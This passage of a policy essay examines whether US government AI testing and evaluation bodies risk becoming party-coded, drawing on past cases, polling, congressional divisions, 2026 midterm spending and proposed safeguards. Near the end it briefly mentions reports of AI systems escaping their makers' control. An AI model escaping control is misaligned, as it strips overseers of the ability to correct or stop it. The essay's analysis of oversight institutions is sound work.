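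A law meant to promote "smart" guns, which fire only for an authorised user, instead hindered their sale. New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 required dealers in the state to sell only smart handguns starting 30 months after one became available anywhere in the United States. In 2014 shops in California and Maryland announced that they would stock a German model, the Armatix iP1. Both backed down after many angry calls, and the Maryland dealer reported several death threats, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). New Jersey's acting attorney general then concluded that the iP1 did not meet the legal definition of a smart gun and so could not trigger the mandate, a decision that NRA-ILA's *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014) reported with approval. The state never enforced the mandate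 and replaced it in 2019. Dealers must now stock at least one smart gun once a state commission has approved a model, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey* by the gun-control group Giffords. All 15 sponsors of the new law were Democrats, according to New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019).

The policy tool explains this case best of the seven. The lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association said that it opposed mandates, not the technology itself (NRA-ILA, 2016), and the gun industry's trade group took the same position. Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who had sponsored the 2002 law, conceded that it had done "the exact opposite" of what she intended. Opponents also helped prolong the problem. *Personalized Handgun Law Backfires* (Pico, 2017) describes how Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, left the original mandate in place by pocket-vetoing an earlier, milder replacement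 because he wanted outright repeal.

The 2014 boycott is weak evidence of party coding by itself, because one sale anywhere could have started the countdown to New Jersey's smart-gun mandate. Even a gun owner who admired the iP1 had a reason to keep it out of the shops. The experience of Andy Raymond, the Maryland dealer, is better evidence. He told WHYY's *That time a Second Amendment advocate agreed to sell a ‘smart gun’* that some customers never came back, and that people who had known him as a champion of gun rights now took him for "some sort of progressive hipster". The label had spread from the law to the gun and then to the person selling it. The iP1's price and performance may also have played a part. The gun and its wristwatch cost $1,798, and the association's reviewers, who were hardly neutral, found the gun unreliable.

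Taken with the seven cases, the smart gun suggests that the choice of policy tool matters mainly because a mandate can turn people against a technology they might otherwise have tolerated. The lack of a mandate did not save the assessment office.

### The limits of seven famous cases

Seven cases are too few to choose between six explanations, especially when each explanation has at least one case against it. The cases are also not independent. DARPA's two programmes shared an office and a director, and the scandal over one gave Congress a reason to close the other. Ron Wyden appears in three of the disputes, and Donald Trump shaped several of the outcomes since 2020. The accusation of censorship made against election monitoring was later made against AI testing. If one politician or one unusual decade explains much of the pattern, the cases provide fewer than seven independent tests of it.

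Selection is a bigger problem. These cases are well known partly because they became political fights, and a programme that worked for twenty years without controversy would not have made the list. NIMD is known mainly because someone compared it with its notorious neighbour. A list of scandals makes government bodies look fragile. Lewis found a similar fault, with the opposite effect, in a study by Herbert Kaufman, which found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. Kaufman looked at the agencies in existence in 1923 and 1973, so he missed any that began and ended between those dates, which made government bodies look almost immortal.

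Measuring the effect of party coding would require a large set of tools chosen before anyone knew their fate, including tools that nobody argued about. Suppose half of the coded tools closed within ten years. At Lewis's average rate, about a third of all agencies would have closed in that time anyway, so coding would account for only about 17 of those 50 percentage points. That estimate holds only if the coded tools were otherwise typical. Politicians may be quicker to attack bodies that are already weak, in which case the weakness would explain both the attack and the closure.

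Most of the evidence is also American. The United States has only two large parties, so a quarrel between politicians easily splits the electorate in two. Because the president and Congress are elected separately, one branch can close what the other supports. Europe's dispute over scanning private messages did not follow party lines, and Britain's AI institute passed from one governing party to its rival without a public fight. It is impossible to tell from one example whether the institute passed easily because of British politics or only because few people knew of it.

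## What the cases predict for AI evaluation and monitoring

American voters of both parties worry about AI and want more regulation of it. Members of Congress are more divided, but mainly over how far to regulate the industry. They have hardly disagreed so far about whether the government should test AI models, so testing does not yet have a party identity.

### What voters think

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in a June 2025 Pew survey were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021, while the share of Republicans had fallen nine points since 2023.

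The parties differed much more in their trust of regulators. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans usually want less regulation, so their greater trust in American regulators probably reflected Trump's return to office two months earlier.

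Polls from 2026 suggest that the shared concern has lasted. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% of Americans want more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Rasmussen Reports, a firm that conservatives often cite, found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two-thirds of voters support regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, deserves less weight because it names no sponsor.

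| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Put safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
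| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

The gap is widest when the question names Trump. Even so, 42% of Republicans in that poll were unsure what they thought of his AI policy, while almost none were unsure about his performance as president. Many Republican voters have apparently not taken a cue from him on AI.

Other polls suggest wide unease about AI but don't show how the parties compare. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold that view. A Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters think Trump's administration and Congress take the risks too lightly.

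Competition with China may eventually divide the parties' voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead.

Few polls have asked specifically about AI testing. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. That is encouraging for evaluation bodies, but respondents answered before any prominent politician had made such a test a party issue.

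An experiment in seven countries has the same limit. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people pairs of invented regulations in December 2025 and asked which they preferred. The regulations differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies had authority, and whether they were national or international. People chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. Whether they leaned left or right made no difference.

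Ideology is not the same as party, and Lundgren and Tallberg's invented regulations had no sponsors. Their results therefore show how people judge AI rules on content. Those judgements could change once politicians become associated with the rules, since opinion in Kahan's HPV experiment depended partly on which side a recognisable expert took. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs, a group that includes most legislators, preferred safety less strongly than others.

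### How Congress divides

In mid-2026 the Washington news site NOTUS tried to classify every member of Congress by their public statements and bills. It found enough material on 256 of the 535. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, compared with less than 15% of the Democrats. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical.

Anusha Mathur, the journalist who classified the members, calls the method "inherently subjective". Sponsoring a bill to add safeguards usually made a member "critical", and calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure usually made one "positive". Mathur then emailed every member to check. So many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical" that about a dozen members moved to the "mixed" category, which lowered the critical share of Democrats by about nine percentage points. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted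 a more positive label. Members who had said nothing about AI could not be classified, and they may be less divided than those who had spoken about it.

The gap measures enthusiasm for the industry and its growth, which doesn't necessarily predict views on testing. Jay Obernolte wants to promote American AI and also wants a larger testing centre. A House committee unanimously approved his bill in June, at about the time NOTUS was describing Congress as split by party.

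Recorded votes on AI have sometimes been nearly unanimous. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking most state AI laws for ten years, and the House voted 409–2 to ban publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Neither vote concerned testing AI systems. Senators could oppose the first measure to protect states' rights, and few politicians would want to defend publishing such images.

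Trump's cues have since gone in the opposite direction. According to Sanders and Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), he signed an order in December 2025 telling officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

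Both parties are also split internally over AI. The Republican senator Josh Hawley wants to ban AI chatbots for minors, while many of his colleagues prefer lighter rules. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes religious and pro-family conservatives attacking the president's AI policy. On the Democratic side, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the party, want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Senator Mark Warner called Sanders' earlier proposal to stop building AI data centres "idiocy", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*.

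Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier think the debate is better framed as populism against institutionalism than as humans against machines. They point out that both progressives and Trump supporters oppose local data centres, and that this opposition could divide Trump's coalition. Splits within each party may have helped keep encryption from becoming a party issue, but splits within both parties over Section 702 did not prevent an 88-point gap between the parties in the House.

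### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, were active in the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Overall, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

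Much of the conflict was within the Democratic Party. The two networks spent $21.3 million in a New York primary supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democratic voters wanted regulation.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First helped Republicans in primaries in Alabama and Nebraska and opposed a Republican congressman in Colorado. It also describes a more partisan appeal by a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, which backed a losing candidate in Kansas with an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Republican voters learn from an advertisement like that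 to associate regulation with politicians they already dislike.

Democrats won control of Congress in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped shape some of the important races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most Republicans backed by either AI camp in close races lost, but Republicans did badly in general, so their losses are weak evidence of how AI affected the vote.

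The parties have mixed incentives after the election. Donors who fund both parties want allies in each, which discourages either party from claiming AI safety as its own. But Rasmussen found that voters prefer Democrats on AI by a significant margin, which gives Democrats good reason to draw attention to how the parties differ on it.

### Six predictions

The earlier cases suggest what is likely to happen to American AI testing, and in what order. Some of these changes have already begun, so the table lists later observations that could still prove each prediction wrong.

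| Prediction | Case it rests on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing moves into classified or White House channels before anyone abolishes it | Total Information Awareness | CAISSI closes and no other agency takes over its tests |
| Public reporting ends before testing does, and is slow to return | Missile defence after 2001 | By the end of 2027, CAISSI regularly publishes results on leading American models |
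| A tie between staff and a disliked company starts a dispute sooner than a test result does | Poindexter and DARPA's two programmes | The next major dispute over CAISSI begins with a finding about a model |
| Tests of speech or bias become party-coded before tests of hacking or weapons | CISA | A poll or roll call finds a party gap on hacking or weapons tests at least as large as on bias tests |
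| A testing body without a statute or strong defenders stays short of money | Office of Technology Assessment | Congress gives CAISSI at least $50 million for 2028 without passing a statute |
| Trust in AI regulators follows control of the White House | Section 702 | After the presidency changes party, Republicans still trust American AI regulation more than Democrats do |

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, not party politics. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed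 doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a wider process whose details are largely confidential.

The resemblance to Total Information Awareness is only partial. Congress moved those search tools into classified programs after a public outcry, whereas nobody in Congress was demanding an end to AI testing. The NSA would have kept tests of hacking ability secret even if the parties had agreed. The first prediction could therefore come true for ordinary security reasons, even if AI testing acquires no party identity.

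The centre's reports provide a clearer sign. By June 2026 the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). But the centre's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released six days after Hsiao's article. If Hsiao's account is right, the instruction did not stop every assessment of a foreign rival.

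White House influence also looks like a more plausible reason the reports stopped than the timing in AP's account suggested. Reuters says that in about April, before the reports stopped, the commerce secretary invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That does not show that either man gave the instruction.

The third prediction rests on less evidence, because the only example so far is the director who lost the job in April, reportedly for having worked at Anthropic. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar argument when he described Bores as a tool of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety research. Democrats could easily object to a testing official from OpenAI in the same way, given Brockman's donations to Leading the Future.

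Officials in the United States and Britain already seem to regard tests of speech as the greater political danger. The American commerce secretary complained of censorship when he renamed the centre in 2025, and Britain excluded freedom of speech from its institute's work. The American centre still checks foreign models for foreign influence, which can involve judging political statements. Republicans may therefore object less to such tests when the model is Chinese.

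Tests of technical dangers can also become partisan. Oversight of biological research became a Republican cause after the argument over Fauci. Distrust of an agency's work on speech can also spread to its work on network security. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about hackers, but political objections to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, have helped delay the law's long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

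Money may be the hardest of the six to predict. The centre's budget has stayed at $10 million, but OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding, and a House committee unanimously supports doubling it. The centre may have better defenders than the prediction assumes. The Office of Technology Assessment also had a statute and still lost its funding, which suggests that defenders on the committees that control spending matter more than a statute.

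Pew's figures fit the last prediction, as does the fall in Democrats' trust in the CDC, but both come from the same presidency, so a good test will have to wait until a Democrat is president. Section 702 is another reason for caution, because Republicans supported it more than Democrats did while Barack Obama was president.

### Ways to protect a testing body

Legislators and campaigners could try several ways to make a testing body less vulnerable, but the earlier cases give reason to doubt each of them.

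A neutral name is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A dull name may have helped NIMD, but the Office of Technology Assessment closed despite having one. A president can also politicise a neutral word. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump has called people who do not say "Super Intelligence" "the enemy", although some federal agencies still use "AI". NIST's renamed page still lists testing, evaluation and standards as part of the work, so the new term has changed the vocabulary more than the stated task. A boring name is worth choosing at the start, but changing the name later is unlikely to win over opponents.

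An agency established by statute is harder to close, but CISA's statute did not protect its work on election rumours. A law that only establishes CAISI would leave officials free to keep every result secret. Congress could instead require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a deadline, with exceptions for dangerous details, and withhold funding if it failed to do so. The Wyden amendment of 2003 imposed a similar requirement on the Pentagon, which delivered its report on the last day allowed. The classified annex passed later that year shows that a broad exception can defeat such a rule.

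The Office of Technology Assessment is the best evidence both for and against a board drawn equally from the two parties. With such a board, the office earned the respect of both parties, and the last Republican chairman fought to save it. But the board could not stop the party leadership from turning the vote on whether to keep the office into a test of commitment to smaller government. A split board could still protect an AI testing body from a president. One health secretary replaced the whole committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, which would be much harder if congressional leaders of both parties appointed the members. A split board would also slow decisions, and the two sides could deadlock over a report that embarrassed a favoured company.

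Having several funders protects against the loss of any one of them. The Center for Internet Security's network for election officials lacked that protection when its federal money ended. But each additional partner also gives critics another target. The Election Integrity Partnership had four member organisations, and its critics used its links with government to argue that it was doing the government's work. Money from AI companies could itself become part of a controversy, as Merck's funding of lobbyists became part of the HPV scandal.

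Publishing methods lets outsiders check whether a tester treated one company more harshly than another. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI entirely on "institutional faith". ABC News notes that the government already publishes data from its car crash tests. In the lawsuit against the election researchers, internal documents eventually helped to clear them of coercion. But openness also helped their opponents, because the false claim about 22 million censored tweets began with a figure the researchers had published. A testing body should still publish its methods, because secrecy would not have prevented invented accusations. It can keep some test questions secret, and it should expect people to quote its figures misleadingly.

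Private and foreign evaluators could keep publishing if the American government stopped. Britain's institute already publishes, and Navigator Research found that Americans trust independent experts outside government and industry most to regulate AI. But outside researchers can be easier to silence than officials. Stanford closed most of its Internet Observatory under pressure from lawsuits and Congress, two years before the researchers won in court. Trust in a foreign evaluator would also divide by party from the start. Pew found a 21-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in trust of European AI regulators, and Trump already describes international control as a globalist scheme.

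A statutory duty to publish, combined with an evenly split board, seems the most useful of these measures because it protects the part of the work that governments have been quickest to drop. Enacting it would require a majority in Congress willing to limit a president's control over test results, and such a majority is easiest to assemble when neither party is sure who will win the next election.

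### Three objections to learning from these cases

Compared with a Pentagon prediction market or a congressional research office, AI is much better known and its developers are far richer. Public attention might make AI less likely to acquire a party identity. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials before the release of ChatGPT and a similar number afterwards. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the party gap fell from 32 points to 16. But attention alone does not prevent a party divide. COVID-19 received even more attention, and opinion on its vaccines divided by party almost immediately.

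A more important difference is that none of the earlier evaluation bodies had to judge companies that were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. These companies could protect a testing body whose approval helps them sell to governments, much as software firms defended strong encryption. They could also press for weak tests, and support from both parties would not prevent that. A body that both parties like because it never embarrasses anyone would avoid a party identity but fail to serve its purpose.

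A serious AI accident might override party loyalties, but agreeing that something must be done would not settle what to do or whom to blame. The attacks of 11 September 2001 persuaded many legislators to accept more surveillance, and in 2026 Trump asked for a voluntary safety pact after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Yet Congress closed Total Information Awareness only two years after the attacks. In the 2023 poll, majorities of both parties thought COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, but oversight of dangerous research still became a Republican cause. After an AI accident, people would quickly ask which company had built the model, which party its executives had funded and who had been president when the government tested it. An existing body with published results would be better able to answer than one that officials set up during the argument.

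The last objection, that party conflict over oversight can be legitimate, is correct. Banning superintelligence, overriding state laws and accepting more risk to stay ahead of China are political choices, and parties give voters a way to make them. Opponents also find faults that supporters miss. Some conservative complaints about the election monitors were fair, including the complaint that analysts had found an outside fact-check for fewer than half of the cases they handled.

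The harm comes when people decide whether a measurement is accurate by asking which party benefits from it. Measurement and party interests are not always easy to separate, because someone has to choose which dangers to measure, and that choice favours some policies over others. If a centre tests models for hacking ability and never for discrimination, Democrats may reasonably object to its priorities without doubting its results. A board with members from both parties could argue about those priorities in public before the tests begin, since a fair argument would be much harder once everyone knows which companies did badly.
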